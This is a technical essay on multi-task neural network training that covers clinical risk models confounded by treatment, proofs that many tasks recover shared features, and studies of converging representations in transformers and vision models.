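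The team knew of ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatics. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Changing one input at a time would have exposed some such patterns, but not those that depend on combinations of inputs. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it had a single weight for asthma, which they could set to zero or make positive.

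### Why 35 extra tasks would not have helped

The way the data arose suggests that extra tasks would not correct the asthma error, even though they can make a network encode more about each patient. This is an inference, and the project did not report it as a result.

Let $x$ be what a doctor knows before admission and $a$ the care the patient then receives. The risk that a network learns from the records is

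$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_a P(a\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,a),$$

an average over the kinds of care that hospitals gave to patients like this one. An admission decision needs a different number, the risk of death if this patient goes home. Nobody in the database stayed at home, so the records contain no examples from which to learn it.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die in hospital. A network that gives asthmatics a 5% risk matches their death rate in the test data exactly. If doctors then send home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, the death rate among asthmatics rises from 5% to 25%.

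The 35 lab results came from the same hospital stays, so training on them adds 35 losses, none of which depends on what happens to patients at home. Averaging over tasks wouldn't remove the error, because the same treatment policy affected all the labels. Training on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't remove it either.

The extra tasks might still have made the shared layer encode how ill asthmatics were on arrival, since early blood tests could show it. But the risk head learns from deaths, and asthmatics seldom died, so it would learn to give them low scores even if the shared layer encoded the danger perfectly. The 2005 network is an especially clear example because one of its extra outputs was whether the patient received inpatient or outpatient care. That label records the doctors' judgement about who needed a hospital bed, but nothing in the training required the risk head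 to raise a patient's score because of that judgement.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 1997. They assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and called the assumption pragmatic. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have given the ideal data, but they rejected this as unethical because it would leave some severely ill people at home.

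### A model that doctors can edit

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which computes risk as a sum of separate terms:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $\beta_0$ sets the average risk. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model had 46 single-input terms and 10 pair terms. A doctor can view each term as a graph, where higher values mean more risk.

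This readable model had an AUC of 0.857. Boosted trees and random forests, which both combine many decision trees, had AUCs of 0.849 and 0.846, and logistic regression had 0.843. Caruana says such models are as accurate as the 1990s networks.

The asthma graph showed lower risk for asthmatics, as the old rule did. An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose the term is −0.3 for an asthmatic whose predicted risk would otherwise be 10%. The model then predicts about 7.6%. Setting the term to zero gives 10%, and changing it to +0.3 gives about 13%. The expert can't determine the right value from the data, so the repair depends on medical knowledge from elsewhere.

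The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, and recommended further investigation. The 1990s project had missed both patterns because its rule learner never produced rules about them. Correcting only the asthma pattern would have left these other possible errors in place, which supports the team's earlier caution.

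In 2015, Caruana and colleagues listed deleting asthma from the data before training as an option for the networks. By 2017, Caruana was arguing that this doesn't work and that suspect variables should stay in the model, where people can see and edit their effects. In the pneumonia data, for example, one of the 46 variables is how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, a patient has. The other nine diseases have their own variables, so a network without the asthma variable could still infer who has asthma by subtracting those nine from the total.

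The model had an AUC of 0.857 before any repair. Asthmatics in the test data also received intensive care, so a model that correctly treats them as high-risk would probably score slightly worse on that data. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Its models predict hospital discharge from clinical notes, and some had relied on phrases that appear only after staff have begun planning the discharge. Reducing this reliance lowered AUC modestly in several settings but made the predicted probabilities more accurate.

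### When harm looks like success

If doctors had used the pneumonia network to send asthmatics home, its mistakes would have become visible when patients with low risk scores started to die. With some harmful models, there is no such warning. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to reduce radiotherapy for dying patients. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

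In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. With radiotherapy for everyone, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive six months. If the fast group doesn't receive it, their survival falls to 30%. The model's AUC for survival then rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. Anyone monitoring accuracy alone would conclude that the model had improved.

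Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Their simulations show that it doesn't require extreme treatment effects. They used no patient records, so the work doesn't show how common such harm is.

A fall in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to the warnings and prevent the problem, the predictions turn out wrong and the model appears to exaggerate risk. Retraining can make matters worse when a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. In another example from the paper, a model gives a group of transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital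 reserves an artificial lung machine for patients above 10%. Without the machine these patients die, and a model retrained on the new records predicts a survival rate of zero.

Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 10% of the patients it assigns a 10% risk actually die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved treatment decisions. If using the model had changed any patient's risk of death, its original predictions would no longer match the death rates.

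Models can also depend on doctors' decisions more directly, by using them as inputs. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) gives the example of a model that simply follows the clinician's action. It is right 90% of the time in a group where clinicians' actions are a reliable sign of illness and 60% of the time in a group where they are less reliable. In the second group, its probabilities have a higher average squared error than always predicting 50%.

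Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend trials that give the model to some clinicians or hospitals, chosen at random, and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Cooper and colleagues proposed a similar trial for pneumonia in 1997. Such trials avoid assigning sick people to stay at home, but they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

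Another approach is to predict each patient's outcome under each available treatment. For pneumonia, this would require records of people treated at home as well as in hospital. The second pneumonia database included outpatients, but doctors had chosen whom to send home, presumably the healthier patients. A model trained on it could fairly estimate the risk of home treatment only if the records captured the reasons for those choices.

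## Many parity tasks: a proof that multi-task training can find the shared features

The pneumonia records limited what any network could learn, however many outputs it had. Theorists can avoid that limit by making up their own data. They choose a few features, make every label depend on them, and ask whether training finds them. Caruana had seen representation bias only in experiments. In *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023) proved for the first time that training a nonlinear network on many tasks can find the shared features.

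In their setting, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Only $r$ features of the input affect any label, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. Each feature is the sign (+1 or −1) of a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights for different features are perpendicular to each other. With those weights as the rows of a matrix $M$, the features are $z=\text{sign}(Mx)$, and the correct label for task $i$ is

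$$f_i(x)=g_i(\text{sign}(Mx)),$$

which is also +1 or −1. (In this section $f_i$ is the true labelling rule, not a head.) The rule $g_i$ differs from task to task, but $M$ is always the same. The network receives only inputs and labels, so it has to discover $M$'s directions for itself. If $d=32$ and $r=3$, success turns every later task from a problem with 32 inputs into a problem with three.

### Which inputs share their labels?

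The simplest tasks to analyse are parity functions. A parity task picks some of the features and multiplies their values together, so the label is +1 if an even number of the chosen features are −1. With two features there are four such tasks, counting the one that picks no features and always answers +1:

| Features $(z_1,z_2)$ | No features | $z_1$ only | $z_2$ only | $z_1z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
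| (+1, +1) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The label agreement between two inputs is the average over tasks of the product of their labels:

$$\beta(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_i\big[f_i(x)\,f_i(x')\big].$$

The product is +1 when a task gives both inputs the same label and −1 when it doesn't. For the first two rows of the table, the four products are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which average to 0. The products also average to 0 for every other pair of different rows, and to 1 when a row is compared with itself. Inputs with the same features therefore agree on all four tasks, and inputs that differ in one or both features agree on half of them.

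The same holds for any number of features. Averaging over all subsets $S$ of the $r$ features gives

$$\beta(x,x')=\frac{1}{2^r}\sum_{S}\prod_{j\in S}z_jz'_j=\prod_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1+z_jz'_j}{2}.$$

Each factor on the right is 1 if the two inputs have the same value of feature $j$ and 0 if they don't, so a single difference makes the whole product zero. We can therefore use the labels from all the tasks together to tell which inputs have the same features, even though the labels don't specify what those features are.

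This property is the theorem's version of task diversity. Collins and colleagues assume that a randomly drawn task gives any two different feature patterns the same label with probability one half. Parity tasks satisfy this, and so do tasks drawn at random from all possible rules on the $r$ features. The balance needn't be perfect. In a simulation with two features, they set the agreement between inputs with different features to 0, 0.1 or 0.5. At the same point in training, the trunk's error had fallen from 2.29 to 0.09, 0.12 and 0.45. Higher agreement therefore slowed learning but didn't stop it.

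### Heads first, then the trunk

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The shared representation, leaving out the biases, is $h(x)=\max(0,Wx)$. Each task has its own linear head $a_i$, and the network's answer for that task is $a_i^\top h(x)$. At the start, $W$ is random, and the biases and heads are all zero.

The order of updates matters. While a head is zero, the output is zero whatever $W$ is, so $W$ receives no gradient. The algorithm therefore takes one step on each head first, which gives

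$$a_i=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f_i(x')\,h(x')\big].$$

Each head is now an average of the hidden activity, with a plus sign for inputs labelled +1 and a minus sign for inputs labelled −1. Substituting these heads into the training loss and averaging over tasks gives approximately

$$L(W)\approx 1-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[\beta(x,x')\,h(x')^\top h(x)\big],$$

where the algorithm treats $h(x')$ as fixed, because it came from the earlier head step. The only way to reduce this loss is to make $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ more alike for pairs with high agreement. For parity tasks, those are the pairs with identical features, and all other pairs drop out of the average. Collins and colleagues call the loss "pseudo-contrastive" because it resembles contrastive learning, in which a network trains on pairs of inputs marked as similar. Here nobody marks the pairs, and the labels of many tasks do that job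 together.

The next step updates $W$. Consider one hidden unit with weights $w$, and split $w$ into a relevant part, which lies in the directions of $M$, and an irrelevant part. The pairs that count have the same signs on the relevant features, and everything else about them varies independently, so averaging over pairs cancels much of the irrelevant contribution. Some remains because both inputs must activate the unit, which makes them somewhat alike in the direction of $w$. Up to a common scale, the gradient step increases the relevant part by $1/(2^r\pi)$ of itself and the irrelevant part by half that proportion.

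A factor of two is enough because weight decay shrinks both parts by the same proportion. With the right settings, the irrelevant part falls to nearly zero and the relevant part keeps about $1/(2^{r+1}\pi)$ of its original size, or 4% when $r=2$. The relevant part also keeps its direction. Since the units started in random directions, they still point in different directions within the relevant subspace and together cover all $r$ features.

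This argument requires the separate heads. When Collins and colleagues trained a version with one head for all tasks, it didn't recover the features.

### Many small tasks against a few large ones

To measure success, the researchers divide the largest irrelevant component of the trunk's weights by the smallest relevant one. The result is zero for a perfect trunk and large if any relevant direction is nearly missing. With $T$ tasks and $n$ examples per task, the error is at most roughly

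$$2^r\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right)=2^r\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}}+\frac{d}{\sqrt{Tn}}\right),$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that vanishes as $d$ grows. The last term depends only on $Tn$, the total number of examples, while the one before it falls only if the number of tasks rises. For a fixed amount of labelled data, the bound therefore favours many tasks with few examples each.

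Training on more tasks reduces chance agreement between the labels of inputs with different features. If the network trains on $T$ randomly drawn tasks, the average agreement between two such inputs varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.25 for 16 tasks. With one task, the agreement is +1 if the inputs share a label and −1 if they don't, so the loss pulls together any two inputs that happen to share a label.

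In a simulation with $d=32$, $r=3$ and 16 hidden units, each training step used 1,024 examples, split equally among the tasks. Over ten runs, the trunk came closer to the true subspace as the number of tasks rose, as predicted, although each task had fewer examples. In another simulation, with four features, the error was much larger when tasks drew three of them with weight 0.3 each and the fourth with weight 0.1 than when the weights were equal.

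One random task usually can't replace many, because its labels don't depend on all the features. With three features, seven of the eight parity tasks leave out at least one. Collins and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2^{-r}$, training on a single random parity task can't guarantee a trunk on which every later task is easy. A linear head would either need a number of hidden units that grows with $d$ or separate the classes by only a very thin margin. This holds for any training algorithm, even with unlimited data from that one task.

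The exception is the full parity task, which multiplies all $r$ features. Its labels depend on everything, but gradient methods need on the order of $d^r$ examples to learn it, against about $d^3$ in total for the many-task method. By those formulas, many tasks need fewer examples only when $r$ is above 3. In simulations they won clearly even at $r=3$. The table gives the trunk's error after 800 steps, from a starting value of 2.89:

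| Examples per task in each batch | Full parity task only | 16 random parity tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.86 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 2.84 | 0.08 |
| 512 | 2.83 | 0.03 |

Sixteen tasks with 8 examples each use 128 examples per batch. The model trained on a single task with 512 examples had four times as many and learned almost nothing about the subspace.

The theorem explains these results but doesn't predict their size well. For 16 tasks with 8 examples each, the bound's main terms come to about 34, while the measured error was 0.27. Part of the gap arises because the theorem covers only one update of the trunk and the simulation ran hundreds.

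The second half of the theorem concerns new tasks. An engineer freezes the trunk, adds a layer of random ReLU units, and trains a linear head on $N$ labelled examples of a new task that depends on the same features. The error is then at most about $e^{r^5}/\sqrt{N}$, leaving out constants and logarithms in the exponent. The formula doesn't contain $d$, so irrelevant inputs no longer make the new task harder. But the bound grows very quickly with $r$, and $e^{r^5}$ is already about 80 trillion when $r=2$. Experiments again did much better than the bound. With three features and 32 training tasks, new heads reached perfect test accuracy with 128 labelled examples. Pretraining on a single random task gave about the same results as using a random trunk, and both got worse as $d$ increased.

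### Diversity for networks in general

The parity proof covers one small network and one training recipe. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, had already studied a broader class of trunks and heads, but assumed that training finds the best fit to the data. Let $C(\mathcal{H})$ and $C(\mathcal{F})$ measure the complexity of the possible trunks and heads, which for simple models is roughly their number of parameters. After training on $t$ tasks with $n$ examples each, and then on $m$ examples of a new task, the excess error on the new task is at most about

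$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}} .$$

Suppose the trunk has complexity 1,000,000 and each head 100, and the engineer has 1,000 tasks with 100,000 examples each. If $\nu=1$, the first term is about 0.10. With 10,000 examples of the new task, the second term is also 0.10. Learning the new task from scratch would give $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}100/10{,}000}\approx 10$, which is no guarantee. Constants and logarithms would change these figures, but the comparison shows that the new task needs only enough data of its own to learn the head.

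The number $\nu$ measures task diversity. For any candidate trunk $h$, let $E_{\text{train}}(h)$ be its average extra error on the training tasks, compared with the true trunk, when each task has the best possible head. Let $E_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the largest extra error on any new task of interest, again with the best head. The training tasks are $(\nu,\epsilon)$-diverse if every candidate trunk satisfies

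$$E_{\text{new}}(h)\le \frac{E_{\text{train}}(h)}{\nu}+\epsilon .$$

In other words, a trunk that does well on the training tasks can't do badly on a new one. With linear heads, $\nu$ is, up to constants, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\alpha_i\alpha_i^\top$, where $\alpha_i$ is the true head for task $i$. With two features and two tasks whose heads are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $\nu$ is 0.5. If 99 tasks use $(1,0)$ and only one uses $(0,1)$, it falls to 0.01. If no task uses the second feature, $\nu$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

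Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, worked out exactly how much a rarely used feature costs in several standard models. For linear regression, the best error that any method can guarantee for the shared subspace is, up to constants,

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda^2n^2T}},$$

where $\lambda$ is that same smallest eigenvalue. Suppose there are 100 inputs, 10,000 examples per task and two features. If half the tasks use each feature, the formula gives 0.014 for 100 tasks and 0.0014 for 10,000. If only one task uses the second feature, then $\lambda=1/T$, and the figures are 0.11 and 0.20. The extra 9,900 tasks make the guarantee slightly worse, because none of them involves the feature that is hard to find.

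The type of head matters as well. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, considered heads made of one ReLU unit,

$$\max\big(0,\ \langle h,w\rangle-(1-\epsilon/2)\big),$$

where $h$ and $w$ have length at most 1. Such a head outputs zero unless the representation points almost exactly along $w$, so each training task gives information about only a small patch of the space. In $r$ dimensions, the number of tasks needed grows at least as fast as $2^r$, which is about a million for $r=20$. With too few tasks, a wrong trunk can have zero error on all of them and a squared error of $\epsilon^2/32$ on a new one. That is an eighth of the largest squared output these heads can produce. The result describes a worst case, in which the proof chooses the inputs, the trunk and the new task to cause trouble.

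Their positive result is that if the training heads are linear and the tasks are diverse, the trunk also works for new tasks that need deeper heads. The parity theorem is an example, since it uses linear heads in training and adds a layer afterwards. In Xu and Tewari's simulations, trunks trained with nonlinear heads gave no significant advantage over learning the new task from scratch. They also show that a single task with many outputs can provide as much diversity as many tasks. This helps explain how a network trained only to classify ImageNet photographs can end up with a versatile representation.

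### Training that misses the shared features

A sample-size guarantee is of little use if training can't find the best trunk. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning* (Ding, Du and Fang, 2026) still described efficient training as a largely open problem, even for linear networks.

*On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which ordinary gradient descent goes wrong. One is that it learns slowly the features that the tasks seldom use, so these features need more training steps as well as more data. Let $\rho$ be the ratio between the smallest and largest eigenvalues that describe how strongly the tasks use each direction. If the engineer has to fix the step size in advance, then on some problems each step leaves at least a fraction $1-4\rho$ of the trunk's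 error, even with unlimited data and ideal inputs. Reducing the error to a tenth then takes at least 57 steps when $\rho=1/100$, and more than 5,700 when $\rho=1/10{,}000$.

The other problem is that the parity setting assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, an assumption real data almost never satisfies. Zhang and colleagues analyse one gradient step on a task that depends on a single direction. With plenty of data, the correlation between the learned direction and the true one is the average variance of the inputs divided by the root-mean-square of those variances, and more examples won't raise it. If half the inputs have variance 1 and half have variance 9, the correlation is $5/\sqrt{41}\approx0.78$.

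They show that KFAC corrects both problems in their models. KFAC is an optimiser that rescales each layer's gradient using statistics of the signals passing through the layer. The proof for the linear network applies once training is already close to the solution. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, helped only mildly in their experiments.

Normalizing the inputs, which may seem an easier remedy, can damage transfer. Suppose the shared feature is $x_1+x_2$, and in training $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 2 and $x_2$ of 1. After dividing each input by its standard deviation, the network receives $v_1=x_1/2$ and $v_2=x_2$, and learns the feature as $2v_1+v_2$. At a new site the standard deviations are swapped, and the engineer normalizes with the new values, so $v_1=x_1$ and $v_2=x_2/2$. The frozen trunk now computes $2x_1+x_2/2$ instead of the shared feature, which is still $x_1+x_2$.

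Cai and colleagues found a related failure in a standard statistical method, which fits each task separately by least squares, then looks for the subspace that the fitted weights share. In one of their examples, uneven inputs bias the result, so it never converges to the true subspace, however many tasks there are. They also use rescaling, but they apply it to the fitted weights to make the errors equal in all directions, then convert the subspace back to the original coordinates.

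Ding and colleagues show that a two-phase version of plain gradient descent, starting from random parameters, reaches an average squared error per task of about $dk/(TN)$ when the noise has variance 1. Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $k$ the number of shared directions, $T$ the number of tasks and $N$ the number of examples per task. With 1,000 inputs, 10 directions, 100 tasks and 2,000 examples each, the error is about 0.05, compared with about 0.5 for fitting each task separately. No method can do much better. But the proof requires that the inputs vary almost equally in every direction and that the tasks use no shared direction much less than the others. These requirements exclude both of the problems that Zhang and colleagues describe.

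### What a new task may ask of the trunk

Tripuraneni and colleagues, and Xu and Tewari, assume that the new task's inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Collins and colleagues allow one change, from normally distributed inputs in training to inputs with features of exactly +1 or −1 afterwards. But both distributions are balanced, and in both the features are independent of each other. This independence matters for robustness because it means no feature can substitute for another, whereas on ALVINN's training roads the edges could substitute for the centre line.

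For linear networks, Zhang and colleagues give a bound that covers a change in the inputs. It includes the term

$$\|F\|^2\,\lambda_{\max}\,s^2,$$

where $F$ is the new task's true head, $s$ is the trunk's remaining error and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the new inputs in any direction. With $\|F\|=1$ and $s=0.1$, the term is 0.01 when that variance is 1. If the new inputs vary 100 times as much in some direction, it is 1. An error in the trunk that was harmless on the training inputs can therefore become serious on others.

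The guarantees also assume that a new head is trained on correctly labelled examples of the new task. They don't cover the old heads under new conditions. They also don't cover fine-tuning that changes the trunk, which Tripuraneni and colleagues leave for future work.

The most important assumption for safety is that the new task depends only on features that the training tasks used. The parity tasks in the earlier table show what happens when this assumption fails. Let $z_1$ be the direction of a bend in the road and $z_2$ whether the lane is clear (+1) or blocked (−1). Suppose we train only on the first two tasks, the constant task and the one that depends on $z_1$ alone. A clear left-hand bend and a blocked one then have the same label on every training task, so their agreement is 1 and the loss pulls their representations together.

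If the trunk gives both images the same representation, every head must give both the same answer. If half the images of each bend show a blocked lane, a braking head would be wrong half the time, even after training on a million correctly labelled images.

A larger trunk might represent $z_2$ in a spare unit, but training does nothing to preserve it. If the heads give that unit zero weight, its incoming weights get no gradient from any task, and only weight decay changes them. With decay of 1% per step, they shrink to $0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004$ of their original size after 1,000 steps. Without weight decay, the feature may remain by chance.

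The same loss of features is built into the parity theorem. Collins and colleagues call every direction outside the training tasks' features "spurious", and their proof relies on shrinking them all to almost nothing. A direction that shows whether the lane is blocked would shrink too.

Good accuracy on the training tasks, or on a held-out task about bends, wouldn't show whether the network had lost information about blocked lanes. The engineer has to test for that by training a head to detect blocked lanes. If the head fails, adding one blocked-lane task to a thousand bend tasks would still leave the feature rare, which is the case Cai and colleagues analysed. Their formula suggests adding more tasks that depend on whether the lane is blocked, or collecting many more examples per task.

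## Seven geometry tasks on one world map: representations converge, but new facts may not spread

The parity theorem assumes that each task has its own head, and its guarantees for new tasks also assume that the trunk stays fixed afterwards. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) drops both conditions. Park trained transformers on questions about a map, compared the representations that different tasks produced, and then fine-tuned the models to add new places. Because the true map is known, Park can check each representation against it.

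The map holds 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people each. Park flattened it by setting each city's coordinates to ten times its longitude and latitude. The networks train on lines of text such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree. They never receive the coordinates, and the random city numbers give no hint of location. The table lists the seven tasks and the shape that the cities' representations formed in networks trained on each task alone.

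| Task | What the answer gives | Shape when trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance between two cities | Threads |
| Triangle area | Area between three cities | Arcs |
| Angle | Angle formed by three cities | Flat sheet |
| Compass | Direction from one city to another | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of a group | Diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | Length around a group of cities | Flat sheet |
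| Crossing | Whether two lines between cities cross | None (training failed) |

These networks use one output layer for all tasks, rather than a separate head for each. The layer produces every answer character by character, and the word at the start of the line identifies the task.

### Linear probes and CKA

For each city, Park recorded 256 activations from the fifth of the network's six layers. A linear probe then predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of those activations, for example

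$$\hat{x}=w^\top h+b .$$

Park fitted the probes on 3,250 cities and tested them on 1,250 others. The probes recovered the coordinates from every network trained on just one task, except the crossing network, and were more accurate for some tasks, such as angle, than for others.

A probe finds only what the researcher looks for, so two networks can both pass this test and differ in most other respects. To compare whole representations, Park used centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, one subtracts the average activation and takes the inner product of every pair of cities, which gives a table of similarities. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables for two networks, then

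$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|},$$

where the top multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\|K\|$ is the square root of the sum of $K$'s squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or enlarging it evenly makes no difference.

For example, suppose one network represents four cities as the corners of a square. If a second network stretches the square to twice its width, their CKA is 0.86. If the second network keeps the east–west coordinate but loses the north–south one, the score is still 0.71. If it keeps the square but adds an unrelated third feature a tenth the size of the others, the score stays above 0.999. A high CKA therefore means that the largest features of two networks are similar, but smaller features can differ with almost no effect on the score.

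### One task, two tasks, three

Some pairs of single-task networks had a CKA as low as 0.48. The distance networks resembled the others least. This is odd, because the distances between cities determine the whole map except for its rotation and reflection, so a lack of information in the task can't explain their unusual geometry.

Training on two tasks made the networks much more alike. Among the two-task networks that Park compared in most detail, every pair had a similarity above 0.84. Some of those pairs had a task in common, but pairs with no shared task (distance and triangle area against inside and perimeter, for instance) still averaged about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. Adding a third task didn't raise the average in those layers, although similarity in layer 3 kept growing.

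The number of distinct training lines may explain some of the change. Every network trained on 42 million lines in total, but a single-task network went through 1 million distinct lines 42 times, and a two-task network went through 2 million 21 times. Better performance doesn't explain the change, since the single-task networks, except the one trained on crossing, were also accurate.

Unlike the other six tasks, crossing stayed near chance when a network was trained on it alone, but networks learned it when it was trained alongside any one of the others. Park suggests that the partner task builds coordinates that crossing can then use, which would make this an example of what Caruana called eavesdropping. A network trained on all seven tasks learned them all. When Park plotted its activations along the directions in which they varied most, a recognisable world map appeared without any probe.

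### Do more tasks leave fewer solutions?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, had proposed a reason to expect such convergence. Their main claim is that networks trained on different data, and for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of the causes they suggest is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Let $R_t$ be the set of representations good enough for task $t$. A network that does $N$ tasks well needs a representation in

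$$R_1\cap R_2\cap\dots\cap R_N ,$$

and each added task either shrinks this set or leaves it the same size. Networks with many tasks therefore have less room to differ. Huh and colleagues count language modelling as many tasks at once, because predicting varied text draws on many abilities.

The city map shows how this could work. If a network doubles every $x$ coordinate and halves every $y$ coordinate, all triangle areas stay the same, but most distances and angles change. Training on areas alone doesn't penalize this distorted map, but training on both areas and angles does.

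But the network could also keep the distorted map and undo the distortion in a later layer before computing angles. The tasks determine what information the representation must contain but constrain its layout much less. Huh and colleagues accept that networks with the same outputs can differ inside. Their argument that representations converge therefore also relies on the hypothesis that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks.

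The argument also compares a list of tasks with a longer list that includes it. Park's most striking comparison is between networks whose lists don't overlap, and the formula alone predicts nothing about that case. Those networks probably converge because all seven tasks depend on the same coordinates. Huh and colleagues similarly concede that narrow systems, such as a network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common.

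Huh and colleagues' own evidence comes from much larger models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures and their captions. For each pair, they found the picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is well above chance, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, but they leave open whether it counts as strong agreement.

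### The dispute over measurement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks have more dimensions in which to match by chance, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, of which researchers often report only the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of captions and pictures and measuring how far the true score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but found little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

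Two replies complicate this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared spanning trees, which connect all the items using the shortest possible total length of links. These links also increasingly matched across networks, so the paper argues that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The match weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths.

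*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) then found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeated the local result. It also found that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When the comparison used fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Whether overall geometry converges in large models is still unsettled.

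These problems hardly affect Park's comparison. All the networks have the same width and depth, and Park compared fixed layers. With 256 activations and roughly 4,500 cities, chance alone would give a CKA of at most about 0.06, whether the networks were trained on one task or two. But the experiment is narrower than the Platonic hypothesis because it uses one architecture and one kind of data, and Park calls the evidence partial.

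*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection, arguing that similar structure can't establish that networks represent the same reality, because they may have picked up the same spurious correlation. Park's probes partly answer this for the cities, since they compare the representation with true coordinates. Deployed models usually have no such map to check against. For example, two driving networks that both rely on guard rails to count lanes might have very similar representations and fail on the same mountain road.

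### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) question whether good performance implies a good representation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so researchers can display any hidden unit's activity as a picture.

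The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Symmetry appears in its early layers and persists. Changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth and still leave a recognisable skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network, with the same architecture, to copy the picture by gradient descent. Its output looks identical, but the two halves of the skull don't match in any layer before the last, and changing one weight usually garbles the image.

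Kumar and colleagues call the second network's representation fractured, because it stores one regularity, the skull's symmetry, in disconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one part of the picture disturbs parts that should be independent. They suspect the same of large language models. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right, but they point out that correct answers alone can't show whether a model has one general method of adding or a larger collection of special ones.

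Drawing one skull is a single task, so this comparison provides little evidence about multi-task training. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network that had to draw many skulls would begin to represent symmetry, but leave the question to future work. Park's two-task networks offer some support for this idea because their representations looked more regular than those of single-task networks.

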